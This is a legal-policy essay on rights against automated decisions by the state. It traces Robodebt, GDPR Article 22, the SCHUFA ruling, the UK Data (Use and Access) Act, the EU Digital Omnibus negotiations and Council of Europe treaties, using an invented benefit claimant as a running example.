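# Constitutional rights against automated decisions by the state

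## What an automated decision by the state is

An automated decision by the state is a decision about a person, made in the exercise of public power, whose outcome comes from software. It may concern a benefit, a permit, a fine, a visa or release on bail. The software may be anything from a short list of fixed rules to a large language model. The practice predates most of the debate about it. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) reports that Norway was already calculating housing benefits fully automatically in 1972.

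Governments automate decisions because software is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can also repeat the same error across many cases. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt calculated welfare debts for more than 400,000 people, often without human oversight or reliable evidence. A Royal Commission later found it illegal. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by a member of the Australian parliament, uses Robodebt to argue for binding rules. Others would go further and put the protection into constitutions. The proposals mostly involve four rights: to a human decision-maker, to reasons, to contest the decision, and to a hearing. How much protection each right gives depends on what the software does and what an official can still change.

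### One claim, four arrangements

Irena, an invented claimant aged 57, applies for unemployment benefit after losing her job when a hotel closed. The statute sets two conditions: 26 weeks of insured work in the past year, and "reasonable efforts" to find a new job. Irena worked 27 weeks, but the register shows only 22 because one employer filed its returns late. In March she applied for just two jobs because her father was in hospital. On the true facts, she meets the first condition and has a good case on the second.

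An official deciding alone may notice the payslips in the file, telephone the employer and make a sensible judgment about March. The official may also be tired, or prejudiced against Irena because of her surname. Langford points out that human decision-making is also a "black box", open to bias, laziness and error, so decisions made without software are not an error-free baseline.

In the next arrangement, software advises and an official decides. The official receives Irena's file with a red flag on it. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto 2024), a study of European migration and asylum systems, finds that states mostly use such tools to sort, flag or supply evidence, and a person signs the decision. From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that put visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave the riskier ones more scrutiny. When this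 was challenged in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. That was formally true, but a flag can still influence the decision. An official who sees one may go along with it when the file needs a second look, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, the software did not take the decisions either, but thousands of families still went into debt.

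Software can also decide by itself, with an official available on request. Irena gets a refusal within seconds, it takes effect, and it is up to her to ask for human review, meaning an examination by an official with the power to change the result. Some authorities limit this by automating only approvals. Norway's immigration directorate lets software approve certain residence and citizenship applications and passes the rest to caseworkers. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, does much the same. According to its *När välfärden blir digital* (2026), fixed rules mainly decide cases where the applicant meets every condition, and officials take the unclear or complicated ones. Irena's application, with its missing weeks, would go to an official, so she would probably wait longer but would not be refused automatically.

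Finally, software may decide with no one able to overrule it. Chaney, relying on press reports, describes an Australian aged care tool of this kind. An assessor examines the person and enters the findings, and a program calculates the support package. Neither the assessor nor a later reviewer can override the result. A reviewer can only reassess the person and re-enter the information, and the review may take up to 90 days.

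Lawyers often use a cruder division. British government guidance from 2021, which the law firm DWF summarises in *UK government publishes public sector guidance on automated decision making*, separates "solely automated" decisions from those in which software assists human judgment. From here on, a solely automated decision means one in which no human has real influence on the outcome before it takes effect. This covers both software whose decisions a human reviews on request and software whose decisions are final, although Irena's position is very different in the two cases. The aged care tool is hard to classify, because the assessor's findings shape the result but the assessor cannot choose it.

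Accounts differ on how far states have moved along this scale. Citron and Calo (2019), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that in the United States, computers have gone from assisting officials to making the decisions, including ending Medicaid coverage for cancer patients and denying food stamps. Palmiotto finds that in European migration, only approvals are fully automated. Both accounts may well be right, since they concern different countries and programmes.

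### Three kinds of software

A fixed-rule program carries out instructions that someone wrote in advance. For Irena, it compares 22 with 26 and refuses. A log can show every step of this, but Citron and Calo note that some American agencies did not keep one. The log cannot show whether 22 is the correct number or whether the programmer translated the statute correctly. Much of the trouble with government software comes from simple errors like these. Chaney observes that most automated decision-making in Australian government, including Robodebt, uses no AI.

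Some legal tests are also hard to turn into fixed rules. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the federal government's bills, and its *Automated decision making* (2025) gives "reasonable efforts" as an example of what an official may have to decide. It warns that parliamentary committees will look for systems that apply preset criteria inflexibly to cases that should be judged individually on their merits. A programmer coding "reasonable efforts" will probably turn it into a number, such as eight applications a month. Irena would then fail the test for March, regardless of what happened to her father.

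To build a statistical risk score, the developer feeds past claims into a system, which finds patterns associated with error or fraud and uses them to estimate the probability that a new claim is faulty. Suppose Irena's claim scores 30 per cent. If the system is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 claims with that score turn out to be faulty. The authority can disclose which variables the system uses and how well the score performed on earlier claims. It can also disclose the weight on each variable if the model is simple, but for a complex model it can usually offer only an approximation. Even full disclosure would not make the score evidence that Irena herself did anything wrong. Sweden's Försäkringskassan used a machine-learning model to select people for fraud investigation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped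 using it after journalists and then the data protection authority looked into it.

Language models learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text. One could read Irena's whole file, including her letter about the hospital, and draft a decision that discusses March in sensible prose. If asked how it reached the result, it will write an answer, but nothing guarantees that the answer describes the computation that produced the decision. A reader can check whether the stated grounds match the file and the statute, but cannot tell from the text alone whether Irena's postcode changed the outcome.

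This upsets a familiar way of sorting the worries. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, treats error and bias as old concerns that AI has sharpened, and counts opacity and the inability to give reasons among the newer ones. Opacity remains. But a language model produces reasons in any quantity, and the difficulty is to know what they are worth. (One can ask the same about an official who decides by instinct and writes the justification afterwards.)

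The reasons for a decision are the facts and legal grounds that justify it to the person it affects. An explanation describes how a system reached its output, and it may not justify the decision. For example, "the model gave high weight to late employer returns" explains Irena's score but is not a legal ground for refusing her.

### Four rights, and how they come apart

Suppose the law entitles Irena only to a human decision-maker. An official could read her file, count 22 weeks and send a one-line refusal with no address for complaints, and her right would still be fully respected.

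If Irena has only a right to reasons, the state may use software to refuse her, but it must send her a letter that gives the section of the statute, the 26 weeks it requires and the 22 weeks on the register. She can then see which employer is to blame for the missing weeks, but she has nobody to tell.

A right to contest lets her challenge the decision and obliges the authority to reconsider and answer. The reconsideration need not involve a person, since the authority could correct the register and run the same program again. The Australian aged care reviews come close to this. If the refusal came without reasons, she has to guess whether to write about the missing weeks or about March. Answering challenges also costs money, and Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have already drastically increased the workload of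 many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

A hearing is a chance to give one's side, in person or in writing, before the authority decides. Irena could tell an official about her father, watch the official type it in, and still receive an automated refusal with no explanation and no right of appeal.

So a legislature can grant any one of the four rights without the rest, but this may not be wise, because in practice they depend on each other. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that any kind of human review requires detailed reasoning, especially about the information and data behind a decision. American law already combines some of the rights. Constitutional due process bars the state from taking life, liberty or property without fair procedure, and Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, describes its core as notice and an opportunity to be heard. That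 description doesn't specify whether a human must hear the case.

### Statute, treaty, constitution

A later parliament, short of money, might pass an act that has software decide every unemployment claim and allows no appeal. Whether Irena would keep her rights depends on their rank in the legal order.

If rights against automated decisions stand in an ordinary statute, a new act can repeal them, but until then the statute binds the agency. In Australia, according to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. An agency therefore cannot hand over its decisions on its own initiative, though Parliament can authorise it to do so. Most current reform happens through statutes. Austria legislated in 2026, and in September of that year Chaney introduced the *Automated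 Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* as a private member. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, works much like a statute, but no single member state can repeal it.

A treaty is a promise between states. If Irena's country has ratified one that protects her, the new act puts the country in breach, and an international court or committee may say so. Whether a judge at home can refuse to apply the act depends on domestic law, which varies between countries. A state can also decline to ratify a treaty, as Langford notes the United States did after signing the international covenant that contains a right to social security.

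A constitutional guarantee binds the legislature as well as officials, and a court can enforce it against the act itself. Voters in the Swiss canton of Zurich have already voted on protection at this level. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights holds a comparable rank within EU law, and Palmiotto describes how the EU's Court of Justice has applied it. The EU had negotiated a treaty with Canada on airline passenger data, under which software would screen travellers before they landed. The European Parliament asked the Court whether the draft was compatible with the Charter. In 2017 the Court answered that it was not, partly because border officials could act against a passenger without reasons based on that person's circumstances, and partly because such screening had a significant margin of error. In a 2020 case on telephone and location data, the Court repeated a further requirement that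 an individual re-examination "by non-automated means" take place before the state takes any measure against someone whom software has flagged.

Judges derived a right to human review from general guarantees of privacy and data protection, and used the Charter to stop a treaty. They did so without first deciding whether the screening counted as an "automated decision", although much data protection law depends on that question. These cases concerned security, and it is less clear that the same reasoning would apply to a refusal of unemployment benefit.

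### The benefits office and the bank

Article 22 of the GDPR, the best-known rule on automated decisions, applies to both banks and benefits offices. There are reasons to expect more of a benefits office. Irena can switch banks, but as Chaney says, people often cannot opt out of the state's decisions. A bank is also largely free to decline a customer, whereas a benefits office must grant Irena a benefit if she meets the conditions, so a wrong refusal withholds something she already has a legal right to.

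Automation may also undermine an agency's legitimacy. Calo and Citron (2021), in a later article also titled *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies are given power because they are expert and nimble, and that an agency that automates gives up the qualities that justified giving it that power. This seems too strong for a program that compares two numbers, such as 22 and 26, but it has more force where the statute requires judgment. The objection doesn't apply to companies, because nobody delegated public power to them.

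### Means to correct decisions, or owed regardless?

Suppose an audit finds that officials decide 8 claims in 100 wrongly and the software 3 (the figures are invented). An error rate is the share of decisions that differ from what the law and the facts require. If the four rights are means to correct decisions, each should be judged by its effect on the error rate. On these figures, having a human decide would mean five more mistakes in every hundred claims. Reasons and a right to contest might still be justified, because they help people like Irena find the software's three mistakes.

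On the other view, the state owes some of these things to anyone it exercises power over, whatever the error rate, so a claimant whom the software correctly refused without giving reasons still has a complaint.

Langford leans towards the first view and wants the debate to follow "a logic of minimizing danger", whether the danger comes from machines or humans. But public administration has never aimed only at accuracy. In *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (2022), a thesis on Danish authorities, Røhl considers nine values, including transparency, responsiveness and respect for the citizen's integrity. Røhl finds that automation tends to support some of these values while undermining others.

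Public opinion does not settle the question either. When Chaney surveyed her constituency, nearly 85 per cent of the 761 responses favoured human oversight of every automated decision. The consultation was local, so the result is weak evidence of what Australians in general think. It also does not show whether people want human oversight because they expect fewer mistakes, or because they think a person should answer for the decision even when it is right. The two groups can support the same law today, but they would disagree once the software made fewer mistakes than the officials.

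## Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have serious consequences for them. It has exceptions, and the one for decisions authorised by law gives national parliaments wide discretion.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link the state's files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The third article gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

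The French legislators were worried about profiling. Their rule would not have covered a program that only compares 22 weeks with 26, because such a program does not assess anyone's conduct. The rule would probably have covered a program that profiled Irena to decide whether she had made "reasonable efforts" to find work.

The European Community adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. In a 1992 memorandum on the draft, the Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective, so an official may give it too much weight and give up responsibility for the decision. Article 15 covered decisions based solely on processing meant to evaluate a person's work performance, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct or the like. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Courts seldom applied it, and some read it narrowly. In 2014 Germany's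 Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if a person at the bank made the final decision.

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, "including profiling", so on its face the software no longer has to evaluate anyone's character or conduct for the law to apply. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, took this view in guidelines it revised in 2018. Its example was a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which need not involve any profile of the driver. Some scholars think Article 22 still applies only where there is profiling. If they are right, Irena has no claim under Article 22 about the 26 weeks, the part of her case where the software relied on a wrong number.

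### Decision, solely, significant effect

The GDPR does not define "decision". In the 2023 SCHUFA case, discussed below, the EU's Court of Justice held that the term is not limited to the act that settles the matter, such as the letter refusing Irena's claim. The narrower reading is the natural one, but it would let an agency keep most of its software outside Article 22 by having an official sign the letter.

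Agencies and companies most often rely on the word "solely" in Article 22. According to the Working Party's guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who routinely approves the software's output does not count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had looked at the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was more than symbolic.

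By the same test, the Australian aged care tool would probably count as solely automated in the EU, since the assessor cannot change the result. The test is harder to apply when an official has full authority to change the result but almost never does. The agency can point to a human decision-maker, so a claimant would need evidence of how officials behave in practice, which usually only the agency holds.

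The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Refusing a social benefit clearly qualifies, and the guidelines give child benefit and housing benefit as examples. The effect need not be negative. An automated approval also changes someone's legal position, so authorities that automate only approvals, as in Norway and Sweden, still need one of the exceptions. Decisions with similarly significant effects include those on credit, jobs, health care and education. It is less clear whether a red flag that only leads to an investigation has such an effect. Someone who waits months for a benefit during the investigation has a good argument that it does.

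### The three exceptions

Software alone may make a significant decision about a person if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception was written with businesses in mind and rarely fits a benefits office. Irena, for example, claims under a statute and has no contract with the office. The consent exception is not much better suited. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, consent to a public authority is unlikely to be free because the authority has so much more power than the individual. If Irena's rent is due and she must choose between a decision by software today and one by an official in three months, she has little freedom to refuse the software.

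That leaves the state with the exception for decisions authorised by law, which countries have used in very different ways. The authorising law must also lay down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

Article 22 also prohibits solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. Irena's letter about March contains health data about her father, so a language model that took the letter into account would need this extra legal basis. Oddly, a cruder program would not need it if it ignored the letter and just counted her applications.

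### The safeguards a bank owes and a benefits office may not

Article 22(3) lists minimum safeguards that apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, express his or her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" and does not specify what they must include.

The GDPR itself therefore gives three rights to a customer whose bank uses software to refuse a loan. Irena has to rely on her country's benefits legislation, which may not include similar rights. The GDPR guarantees less protection against a benefits office than against a bank, although there were reasons to expect more of the benefits office.

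This arrangement can be defended on the grounds that parliaments know their own administrations, and a speeding fine may need different safeguards from a disability pension. Some parliaments did fill the gap. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, an authority that used software alone to take a significant decision authorised by law had to tell the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. But the arrangement relies on the legislature to protect people from a system it has just approved, often to save money.

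Recital 71 of the GDPR, by contrast, lists human intervention and the chance to challenge a decision among the safeguards for all three exceptions, and adds an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, and the EU's legislators left this wider list out of the article. Article 23 also allows EU or national law to restrict the rights in Article 22 for important public objectives, expressly including taxation and social security. Any such restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of fundamental rights.

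The EU adopted the Law Enforcement Directive on the same day in 2016 as the GDPR. The directive covers the police and other authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Its Article 11 tells member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions. That law must provide appropriate safeguards, including "at least the right to obtain human intervention". Article 22 of the GDPR does not set this minimum for decisions authorised by law.

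Suppose software wrongly concludes that Irena invented her missing weeks. If the police use that result against her in a criminal investigation, the directive guarantees that she can ask for human intervention. If the benefits office uses it to stop her payments, Article 22 does not expressly guarantee this, although losing the payments may hurt her sooner than the investigation would. The directive is weaker in other respects, because it mentions the rights to express one's view and to contest the decision only in a recital, not in its Article 11.

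### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is Germany's leading credit information agency. It calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts, and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

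OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no action against SCHUFA. She then sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA itself takes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly to include the result of calculating a score. The calculation was clearly automated, since scoring someone's ability to pay is a form of profiling. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had reported that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores a loan in almost all cases.

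The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's act counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about the logic of automated decisions. The bank would have to provide that information if its own decision was solely automated, but it would generally not have it, because SCHUFA had calculated the score.

After the judgment, public agencies can rely much less on an official's signature to show that a decision wasn't automated. Suppose a benefits office buys fraud scores from a company, and its officials refuse almost every claim with a high score. By the Court's reasoning, the company makes the decision when it calculates the score, so it needs an exception under Article 22. It has no contract with the claimants and they never consented, so in practice it needs a law that authorises the decision. If the office calculates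 the scores itself, the scoring is still an automated decision, even if officials formally decide the claims.

This extends the ruling, since the Court was answering a question about credit and contracts. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended it in this way two weeks later. Its case concerned a tool that the public employment service had designed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups, which advisers would use when deciding what support to offer. The employment service argued that advisers made the final decision. The Austrian court held that this was not enough to resolve the case, and sent it back for a finding on how far the score determined what the advisers did.

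Neither court defined "strongly". Officials who depart from the score in 40 cases out of 100 are probably making the decisions themselves, but it is hard to say that of officials who depart from it in only 2. A low figure can mean, however, that the score is usually right and careful officials keep agreeing with it, so a court would have to look at how they work as well as how often they disagree. The ruling may encourage agencies to keep records of this, but it may also encourage them to have officials override a few scores for appearances.

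The Court also addressed the gap in paragraph 3. Citing recital 71, it said that when a law authorises automated decisions, the suitable measures must include at least human intervention and the chance to express a view and challenge the decision. If national courts follow this, Irena has the same minimum rights as a bank customer. But the statement was a step in the Court's reasoning, not part of its formal answer to the Wiesbaden court, and no benefits office was there to argue against it. It is probably the best argument available to a claimant whose benefits legislation lacks these safeguards, but the rights would be more secure if the article itself contained them.

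### A prohibition, or a right one has to invoke?

Under Article 22, a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this is a right that people have to invoke or a prohibition. If people have to invoke it, an automated refusal is lawful until the person affected objects. A prohibition would make the refusal unlawful from the start unless an exception applies, even if the person never finds out that software was involved.

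The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that people must invoke themselves rather than as a prohibition. The article is also in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object, and people have to exercise the other rights in that chapter themselves. In the Law Enforcement Directive, the same legislators used the word "prohibited" when they wanted a prohibition.

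The exceptions favour reading Article 22 as a ban on automated decisions rather than a right to object to them. If software could decide until someone objected, a company would hardly need explicit consent, because the person's silence would be enough. The exceptions would also make little difference. In an ordinary case a person could object and get a human decision, and in a contract case they could demand human intervention under paragraph 3, which is nearly the same thing.

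The Working Party had chosen the second reading in its guidelines, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice agreed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it. Both sides in the current argument over reform start from this reading. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, defends what it calls a general ban. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who favours looser rules, also describes the Court's position as a prohibition in principle.

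The difference is considerable for most people, because few would know they had something to object to. A data protection authority can also act against a prohibited practice without waiting for a complaint. For people dealing with the state, the difference matters mainly when an agency has automated its decisions without legal authority. Once a statute authorises the software, the prohibition no longer applies and only the safeguards remain.

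### How Britain replaced the rule

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR as domestic law, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow software alone to make significant decisions, provided that the required safeguards are in place. The old approach of forbidding such decisions unless an exception applies still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

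The Act's safeguards are quite strong. A person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to every significant decision that software takes alone, including those authorised by law. The Act removed most of the prohibition, but it gives people the same safeguards whether they are dealing with a benefits office or a bank, which Article 22 does not expressly do.

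Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful and which effects count as significant. Parliament has to approve the regulations but cannot amend them, so a government could narrow the safeguards considerably, or widen them, without passing another act.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, describes the changes to the GDPR as targeted clarifications that leave its core intact. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in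 which they are permitted, and would make the contract exception easier to use.

Under the first change, the three exceptions would become three conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might be less strict with a list of permitted cases. The practical effect is hard to predict, because the Commission's draft still allowed these decisions "only" where one of the conditions was met.

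The second change concerns the contract exception. At present, a company that relies on this exception has to show that it needs an automated decision, and the possibility of using a human counts against it. The Commission's draft recital, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, would have let a company automate a decision even if a person could make it. Under the recital, a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

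The proposal would change little for Irena directly, because her benefits office relies on authorisation by law, and the Commission left that condition largely unchanged.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, first rejected the redraft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports that the Council's text of February 2026 deleted both the change to Article 22 and the recital, and welcomes this. But the Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included a new version of the change, which restored the words "right not to be subject to". Barczentewicz explains that this preserves the prohibition, while the looser contract test survives only in a recital. Barczentewicz regrets this, and also complains that the draft leaves the criteria for automated decisions to the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor. That complaint seems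 overstated for Article 22, since the GDPR already gives the Board the task of issuing guidelines on those criteria.

In the May draft, the governments also rewrote the paragraph on safeguards. They again guaranteed human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the outcome only for decisions based on contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, they required only "suitable measures" from the state.

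The negotiations then slowed. The Council was due to settle its position at the end of June, but a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article by the Czech trade association AAVIT. Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the joint draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee.

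The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The press coverage concentrated on other parts of the package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* discusses the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but not Article 22. The wording of Article 22 may have changed again since May.

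Parliament must still agree on its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. In November, an opposing coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the version of Article 22 adopted in 2016 still applies.

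## The Council of Europe treaties

The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states. It is separate from the European Union and from the Council of the EU. Its members include every EU country and many countries that the GDPR does not bind, such as Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine.

The Council of Europe cannot legislate for its members. Governments negotiate a treaty, and a state takes on the obligations only when it ratifies. A signature mostly signals that the state intends to ratify. Agence Europe's *In 2025 Council of Europe consolidated its support for Ukraine* describes the European Convention on Human Rights as the organisation's flagship instrument. Every member state is a party to the convention, and individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights for breaching it. Being a party is tied to membership. Russia ceased to be a party six months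 after its exclusion from the organisation, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). Most of the other treaties are optional, and individuals cannot enforce them before an international court.

Two of the optional treaties deal with automated decisions. Convention 108+ is a data protection treaty that lists rights of individuals. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence mainly sets out measures for governments to take.

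### Having one's views considered

The original Convention 108, from 1981, lets people see and correct the data that others hold about them, but it has no rule on automated decisions. The Council of Europe adopted a modernised version, known as Convention 108+, in May 2018, a week before the GDPR began to apply. In a proposal that EU countries ratify Convention 108+, reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission listed a rule on automated decisions among its new rights.

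Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018) gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It begins much like Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies and provides a right to human intervention under two of its exceptions. But Article 9 is a right to be heard. It allows software to decide alone as long as the person's views are considered, and it does not mention a human decision-maker.

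The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) states that people must be able to put their arguments "in a meaningful manner". In particular, before anyone uses the data, they should have the chance to show that it may be inaccurate. Irena could therefore send in her payslips before the program compares 22 weeks with 26. The right to contest in Article 22 helps only after the refusal, when she may already have missed a rent payment.

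The treaty does not specify who has to consider her views. The drafters expected that people would usually send their views to the body in charge of the data, here the benefits office. With a fixed-rule program, an official would have to consider them, because software that counts weeks cannot interpret a letter about a hospital. A language model can read the letter and change the result, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy Article 9.

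The wording seems to allow it. If an official with the power to change the outcome had to consider Irena's letter first, the decision would no longer be solely automated, and the words about her views would add nothing. But the drafters wrote that human dignity requires safeguards so that people do not become "mere objects" of data processing. A court could conclude from this that only a person can meaningfully consider someone's views.

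### What a statute can take away

The right to be heard in Convention 108+ has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so a bank that lets software decide on loans would normally have to take its customers' views into account. The right has an exception for decisions authorised by law, but the law must lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person, as in the GDPR. The treaty does not specify what these measures must include, and it has no counterpart to the GDPR's recital 71, which the EU's Court of Justice cited in SCHUFA when it interpreted the same phrase as including human intervention.

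This exception matters most for people like Irena. The drafters named the refusal of a social benefit as a case where a person particularly needs to be heard, but they added in the next sentence that nobody can exercise the right if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable measures. If Irena's parliament passes such a law, she again depends on the safeguards parliament chooses.

Article 9 also entitles people, on request, to "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when someone applies the results to them. This right does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated, so Irena could use it if an official refused her claim after seeing a red flag. The exception for decisions authorised by law does not affect it. The drafters used credit scoring as an example, and wrote that applicants should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no" as well as the answer.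 SCHUFA told OQ less than that, but the drafters also mentioned commercial secrecy among the interests that can justify a restriction, so a company in SCHUFA's position would still have an argument for disclosing less.

This is a right to an explanation rather than to reasons, so the benefits office could satisfy it without telling Irena a legal ground for its refusal.

A state that wants to withhold the reasoning must rely on Article 11, which permits restrictions on the rights in Article 9 only through a law that respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate for a listed purpose. According to the drafters, a restriction is necessary only if it meets a pressing social need that less intrusive means cannot meet. The listed purposes include national security, crime prevention, the state's important economic and financial interests, and "other essential objectives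 of general public interest". A benefits office could argue, for example, that people would evade its fraud checks if they knew how the checks worked.

The exception for decisions authorised by law contains no express test of necessity, so it is legally easier for the state to refuse to hear Irena's views than to refuse to tell her how its system works.

Irena may gain most from a more modest part of Article 9, the right to have wrong data corrected free of charge. If the register showed 27 weeks, the same program would count the first condition as met. She would still need a person or a program to consider her explanation for March.

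### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other states outside Europe took part in the negotiations. The treaty applies to AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts these with simpler software that follows rules defined solely by people.

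The Framework Convention therefore does not cover the program that compares 22 with 26, and it would not have covered Robodebt. Convention 108+ covers both, since it applies to the processing of personal data by any kind of software. The Framework Convention would cover a machine-learning model that scores Irena's claim for fraud risk, or a language model that drafts the refusal of her claim.

States must apply the Framework Convention to public authorities and to private companies that act on their behalf, such as a contractor that calculates fraud scores for a benefits office. For other companies, states only have to "address risks and impacts", and each declares how it will do so. These declarations differ, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Norway will apply the treaty's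 principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Framework Convention requires at least as much of public authorities as of private companies.

States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although human rights law still applies to those activities. The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters say that it does cover ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. However, a government may be tempted to describe border screening or fraud by foreign networks as a security matter.

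Stoyanova (2025), who studied the available negotiation documents, finds that the negotiators lowered the treaty's concrete level of protection. The drafters wrote that they did not intend any provision to create new human rights. Most articles oblige states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may decide that its existing law is enough.

Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The drafters explained that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", but the article specifies no measures, and a claimant could hardly build a case on it alone. Article 8 requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks. In the drafters' view, transparency should include telling people how far consequential decisions are automated, and could include listing the factors a system uses. They conceded that even the developers of an AI system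 often cannot trace how it reached a particular result.

Article 14, on remedies, would probably be more useful to Irena. It requires states to ensure that authorities document relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. Where appropriate, the people affected must receive this information, in enough detail to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system". They must also have an effective way to complain to an authority.

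This standard is practical because it depends on whether the person could use the information to challenge the decision. A general description of the method, such as the one SCHUFA gave OQ, might well not meet it. The article also covers an official's decision that relied heavily on a score, so the parties would not have to argue about whether the decision was solely automated.

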